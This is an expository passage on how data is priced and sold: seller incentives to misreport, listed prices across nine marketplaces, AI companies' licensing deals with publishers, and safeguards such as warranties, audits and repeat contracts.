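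Firms can learn from repeated sales and hire advisers who understand the rules. Cason and Plott's participants improved after one attempt, so a data broker that sells every week might make fewer mistakes than a student who sells once. The broker might also find profitable lies that the student would miss. Honest reporting by beginners is therefore weak evidence that professionals would report honestly under the same payment rule.

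A firm also acts through employees, whose interests may differ from its own. Suppose the licensing manager in this example earns a 1% commission on the sale price and bears none of the lost advantage. The manager does best by reporting a reservation price of zero, so that the sale always goes ahead. This raises the manager's average commission from $3,200 to $5,000, but the firm loses $100,000 on average. Under the random-price method, the manager honestly reports what the sale is worth to the manager rather than to the firm. This problem cannot arise in simulations that treat each firm as a single trader, or in experiments where people sell their own details.

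Researchers could test professional traders by assigning them reservation prices, as Cason and Plott did, and giving them datasets with known error rates. The researchers could then count how often traders misstated their costs or the data's quality. But traders with assigned prices would not have to work out how much they would lose if a competitor had their data, which is one of a real firm's main difficulties.

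## Observation of working data marketplaces

Firms that sell real data have to work out what a competitor's access would cost them, but they don't disclose the figure. Outsiders can see only the seller's listed price, if there is one.

### What sellers list

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DaDaDa*, collected the public listings of 16,147 data products. They started with 60 marketplaces, found only 20 whose catalogues they could freely browse and copy, and kept the nine that covered a wide range of subjects and described their products in enough detail.

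| Marketplace | Products | With a stated price above zero | Free | By negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datarade | 4,396 | 1,986 (45.2%) | 0 | 2,410 |
| AWS Data Exchange | 3,702 | 1,606 (43.4%) | 2,096 | 0 |
| Snowflake | 2,585 | 237 (9.2%) | 2,348 | 0 |
| Databricks | 2,004 | 0 | 1,610 | 394 |
| Zhejiang Big Data Exchange | 838 | 833 (99.4%) | 0 | 5 |
| Canton Data Exchange | 792 | 14 (1.8%) | 0 | 778 |
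| Beijing International Data Exchange | 714 | 202 (28.3%) | 510 | 0 |
| Guiyang Global Big Data Exchange | 669 | 51 (7.6%) | 142 | 476 |
| Shanghai Data Exchange | 447 | 0 | 0 | 447 |
| All | 16,147 | 4,929 (30.5%) | 6,706 | 4,510 |

Fewer than a third of the products have a stated price. The earlier study *Understanding the Price of Data in Commercial Data Marketplaces* (Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris, 2023) suggests that marketplaces stock free data to attract their first buyers, who then attract paying sellers.

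Prices vary enormously, partly because sellers charge in different ways.

| Payment type | Products | Where most prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | 2,854 | $100 to $100,000 for 12 months |
| One-off purchase | 1,450 | $10 to $10,000 |
| Pay per use | 627 | $0.01 to $100 for each use |

Buyers can rarely look at the data before buying it. Sun and colleagues found 255 samples that anyone could download, all on Datarade. That is one for every 63 products, although some sellers may provide samples or trials on request.

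### Predicting the price from the listing

Sun and colleagues trained several models to predict a product's listed price. The inputs included the title and description, the subject category, the countries covered, how often the seller updates the data, and the payment type, but not the names of the seller or the marketplace. The best model explained about 83% of the variation in the logarithm of the price (R² = 0.83).

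That is less precise than it sounds, because the average error is a factor of about 2.2. A typical prediction for a $10,000 product might be $4,500 or $22,000. The R² is also high partly because distinguishing a ten-cent query from a $10,000 subscription already accounts for much of the variation.

The text description had the most influence on the price predictions for each payment type. For subscriptions, its average effect was about seven times that of the next input, the countries covered. But when Sun and colleagues trained a model on all payment types together, the description and title alone gave an R² of only 0.65, compared with 0.78 for the other inputs alone and 0.83 for all inputs combined. These results are compatible because the other inputs include the payment type, and once that is known, the description is the most useful input for distinguishing cheap products from expensive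 ones.

The predictions were worse for a marketplace excluded from the training data. One model, trained on the other eight marketplaces, reached an R² of 0.74 on Snowflake's products, and its predictions were off by a factor of about 4.5 on average.

None of this shows that the descriptions are honest. Suppose 1,000 firms sell lists of business contacts. Half advertise 95% accuracy and ask $5,000, while the others make no claim and ask $2,000. A model that learns this pattern will predict every price correctly even if the advertised lists are only 60% accurate, because it has learned only how sellers' claims relate to the prices they ask.

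Sun and colleagues hope that such predictions will help sellers and buyers agree on a price. If a marketplace used them as suggested prices, a seller in this example could raise the suggestion by $3,000 just by claiming 95% accuracy. Sellers gain by exaggerating when the price depends on an unchecked claim, as in an auction where nobody checks the winner's data.

### An earlier price study

Azcoitia and colleagues studied 215,075 products from ten marketplaces and 30 sellers' own websites. More than 90% of the products came from one marketplace where almost all the data was free, and only 4,162 products had a clear price. The median subscription price was $1,417 a month, and the highest was $150,000 a month. The median price for one-off purchases was $2,176.

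Their best model had an R² of 0.84, almost the same as in the later study. The description and the volume of data together accounted for at least half of its predictive power. For marketing data, the words "quality" and "accuracy" in a description were among the useful signals, but Azcoitia and colleagues note that these are qualities "as advertised by sellers".

Volume mattered much less in DaDaDa, possibly because many listings don't give it as a separate figure. Sun and colleagues filled in a default value for those listings, while Azcoitia and colleagues extracted many of these figures from the descriptions by hand.

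*What Is the Price of Data?* (Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris, 2021), an earlier version of the study, also looked at how individual sellers set prices. One charged about 50 cents per podcast for a collection of podcast details. Another sold mobile network data at a few price levels, depending on the size of the covered country's economy. Sellers can apply such rules using facts they can look up, without anyone having to find out how much the data would improve a buyer's forecasts.

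Both studies record asking prices, not sales. A dataset can stay listed however many times it sells, because the seller never runs out of copies, so a long listing doesn't suggest that the price is too high, as it would for a house. The listed price also leaves out private discounts, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The seller's reservation price can't be inferred from it either, since a firm that would accept $300 may ask for $3,000.

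### How AI companies pay for data

The largest known payments for data come from private contracts, and most of their prices aren't public. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) compiles 73 publicly reported deals for data to train or run AI systems. Only 16 had a public price, totaling about $677 million. News Corp's five-year contract with OpenAI made up more than a third of that total. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals.

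Negotiated contracts were still common in late 2026. In November, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported that the magazine publisher had signed a multi-year agreement. But *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) describes a log of deals kept by Rob Kelly, who finds that they are becoming less likely to include the right to train models on the content.

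Jia and colleagues found that payment for data, where there is any, is often a lump sum. A lump sum gives the buyer no reason to hide how useful the data was, but it also gives the seller no further stake in the data's quality, as they point out.

The price may also cover more than data. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. If an AI company values a newspaper's archive at $1 million and expects the newspaper's lawsuit to cost it $5 million, it might pay up to $6 million for a contract that provides the archive and ends the lawsuit. An outsider who saw only the total could greatly overestimate the archive's value.

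Perloff and Woo report in *Amazon Discusses AI Content Marketplace With Publishers* that publishers have been pushing for payments that rise with use. They also report that Amazon was planning a marketplace for publishers' content and that Microsoft had just launched a service connecting publishers with AI buyers.

The internet company Cloudflare developed a simpler kind of usage fee. EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping* explains that a website can block an AI company's crawler (a program that copies web pages), admit it for free or set a price for each visit. Condé Nast, Time and the Associated Press were among the first to join the test version. Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They've Struggled to Block* said it was too early to tell whether such fees would become widespread.

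A fee per visit is a posted price, so a buyer cannot lower it by pretending to value the page less. But the fee covers only copying the page, so a company that pays one cent and keeps the copy could use it in a million answers, unless its licence forbids this.

Financial data companies also charge for access by AI agents, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and software. Jones (2026) complains in *Data vendors are vagueposting about MCP prices* that none of them will say how much they charge. Without public prices, a bank that receives a quote cannot tell whether its competitors pay half as much.

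### Marketplaces for organisations and individuals

Some new marketplaces let sellers set their own prices. The Mozilla Data Collective, founded by the non-profit Mozilla Foundation, began with speech recordings in about 300 languages, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). By May 2026, more than 190 vetted organisations were sharing over 600 datasets there, according to a Mozilla Foundation press release (2026). Paid licences followed on July 30, according to Pangeanic, a language-technology company and one of the first sellers.

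The seller keeps the whole licence fee, and the buyer pays the platform another 5%. As with any posted price, the buyer has no reason to lie, but the seller does best by asking for more than its reservation price.

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $300, and buyers' values are equally likely to be anything from zero to $2,100. The seller earns the most by asking for $1,150, which costs the buyer $1,207.50 with the platform's charge, compared with $315 if the seller asked for $300. The higher price excludes buyers who value the data at between $315 and $1,207.50, who are more than two in five of all buyers.

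Individuals can also sell their data. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) describes an app that records selected activity on a person's phone, such as shopping and social media use. Users set the price after seeing Verb's estimate, and they can charge more if they share more. This could tempt some users to pad their records with fake searches. Much of the data is new, since the app starts recording only after it is installed.

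Earlier attempts to pay consumers for their data struggled, Axios notes. In 2024, a company called Vana let Reddit users pool their data and sell it to AI companies. Axios' *New wallet app lets users store their own training data* (2025) reported that the rewards for individuals were still low.

### How much of the theory is in use

Every product in DaDaDa is free, has a negotiable price or is sold in one of the three ways already described. Pay-per-use pricing charges for the amount of data the buyer takes, not for how much the data helps. So under the nine marketplaces' standard payment types, buyers can't bid for accuracy, and sellers aren't paid by Shapley value or by how their data compares with other sellers' data. Private contracts might still tie payment to results.

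A scheme for news publishers comes closer to paying for contribution. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo has joined the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content used in AI search. Deck (2026), summarizing that report, explains that each publisher's share depends on how much of its content an AI product uses and whether the product credits the publisher. A publisher might earn less when an article is used only to check a fact.

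This measures use, which can differ greatly from marginal contribution. If two newspapers publish equally good reports of the same event, and the AI product picks one at random for each answer, both earn money although either report could replace the other. A newspaper could also raise its share by publishing its report on a second website, much as a copied dataset raises a seller's Shapley payment, so the collective would need to detect duplicates. Yahoo joined only in November 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether publishers will try this.

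Sharing revenue with the people who created the data is rarer still. Jia and colleagues found it in six of the 73 deals they examined. Only one of the six had a public revenue figure, which was $2,500.

*D2M* (Srivastava, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a prototype marketplace in which buyers bid for a trained model and sellers train it on their own computers without handing over their data. The software pays 30% of the winning bid to the operators of the computers that combine the results and divides the rest among the sellers according to their measured contributions. Srivastava and colleagues tested it with 50 to 200 simulated sellers on standard image datasets, so the test doesn't show how firms would behave.

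The winner pays its own bid, which rewards buyers for bidding less than the model is worth to them. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that honesty is every participant's best strategy. The auction also serves only the highest bidder, although the same data could have trained models for the others.

### What sellers and buyers rely on instead

Marketplaces use several safeguards against dishonesty. The Mozilla Data Collective checks organisations before they can list data, which makes it harder to sell under several names. Sellers can require buyers to explain how they will use a dataset before they get access. In Entrepreneur's *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*, the collective says it combines human review, automated checks, binding contracts and user reports of problems, but acknowledges that these cannot exclude every bad actor.

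Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* state that each licence is an agreement between the supplier and the user, so the platform is not a party to the sale. A buyer who receives false data may therefore have to pursue the supplier, perhaps in another country.

A warranty can give the buyer an enforceable promise about data quality. Suppose a seller promises that at most 5% of its contact records are wrong and offers a refund if a check of 200 records finds more than 20 errors. The check would find about 10 errors in a list with a 5% error rate, which would almost never fail, and about 80 in a list with a 40% error rate. Checking each record costs $5, so the buyer would spend $1,000. This works for phone numbers, because somebody can call them, but less well for a promise that the data will improve a forecast, because the buyer controls the model and can spoil the result.

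*Audits* deal with dishonest buyers. Stock exchanges that charge for each person using their data often reserve the right to inspect a customer's records. If a bank pays $100 a month for each user and reports 60 users when it has 100, it saves $48,000 a year. If the exchange audits one customer in five each year and recovers only the unpaid fees, the bank still gains on average. To remove that gain, the exchange would have to add a penalty of at least $192,000, four times the unpaid fees.

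Software can also help buyers judge data before they use it. Bowie (2026), in *Firms get AI access to LSEG data via DataBP admin layer*, reports that the London Stock Exchange Group is letting customers' AI tools request and evaluate its data. These tools resemble the agents that inspect data on a buyer's behalf, but the seller must still trust the customer not to keep what the tool has read.

*Repeat contracts* give sellers a financial reason to be honest without any special payment rule. Suppose a seller makes a profit of $900 a month from a subscription and could save another $500 a month by no longer correcting errors. If the buyer takes three months to notice and then cancels, the seller saves $1,500 but loses $900 for every further month the buyer would have stayed. The seller therefore earns more by correcting errors if the buyer would have stayed for at least two months after that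 point.

About 58% of the paid products in DaDaDa with a listed payment type are subscriptions, so many sellers face the risk that buyers will withhold later payments. The buyer of an old archive usually pays once and doesn't have this leverage. Repeat contracts therefore protect buyers least when the data is already complete.

*Reputation* can protect these buyers too, if they tell others about bad data. But neither price study can show how much a good reputation is worth, because both removed sellers' names before training their models.

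### Why practice differs from theory

Measuring how much data improves each buyer's model is expensive and requires trust. That is a good reason not to use bids for accuracy or Shapley payments, but it doesn't explain why so many sellers hide their prices, because a seller can post a price without measuring anything.

Sellers may hide prices so that they can charge each buyer a different amount. Suppose a dataset is worth $50,000 to a bank and $5,000 to a small company. The most profitable single price is $50,000, which excludes the small company. If the seller can tell the two apart, it can charge the bank almost $50,000 and the small company almost $5,000, earning more and serving both. But buyers then have a reason to pretend they are poor or uninterested, which they don't have when the price is posted.

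Jia and colleagues blame unequal bargaining power, arguing that private negotiation favours large AI companies and the firms that aggregate data, and leaves the people who created the data with little influence over the price. Some publishers are organising in response. Stanciuc (2026), in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*, reports that more than 40 publishers have joined a group that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. The small number of deals that share revenue fits Jia and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't prove that bargaining power is the cause, because dividing small sums among millions of contributors would be expensive even for a buyer who wanted to do it.

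There is also a theoretical reason to bargain. When one publisher negotiates with one AI company, no pricing rule that gets both to report their values honestly can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. A mechanism might still do better than bargaining, but with only a few large deals, neither side has much reason to accept a rule that could cost it millions. Sellers may also care who gets the data, so they may refuse an auction that could award it to a competitor.

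Whether sellers publish prices also seems to depend on the marketplace. On the Zhejiang exchange, 99.4% of products have a stated price, while on the Shanghai exchange all products are open to negotiation. The exchanges may attract different sellers, but a difference this large suggests that their rules or customs also affect this.

Sun and colleagues point out that nobody has tested the theoretical mechanisms against real market prices. Collecting more listed prices would not be enough, because they don't include bids or results. A marketplace could learn more by randomly assigning similar datasets to two pricing rules, then comparing how many datasets sold under each, what sellers earned and how many errors an independent check found.
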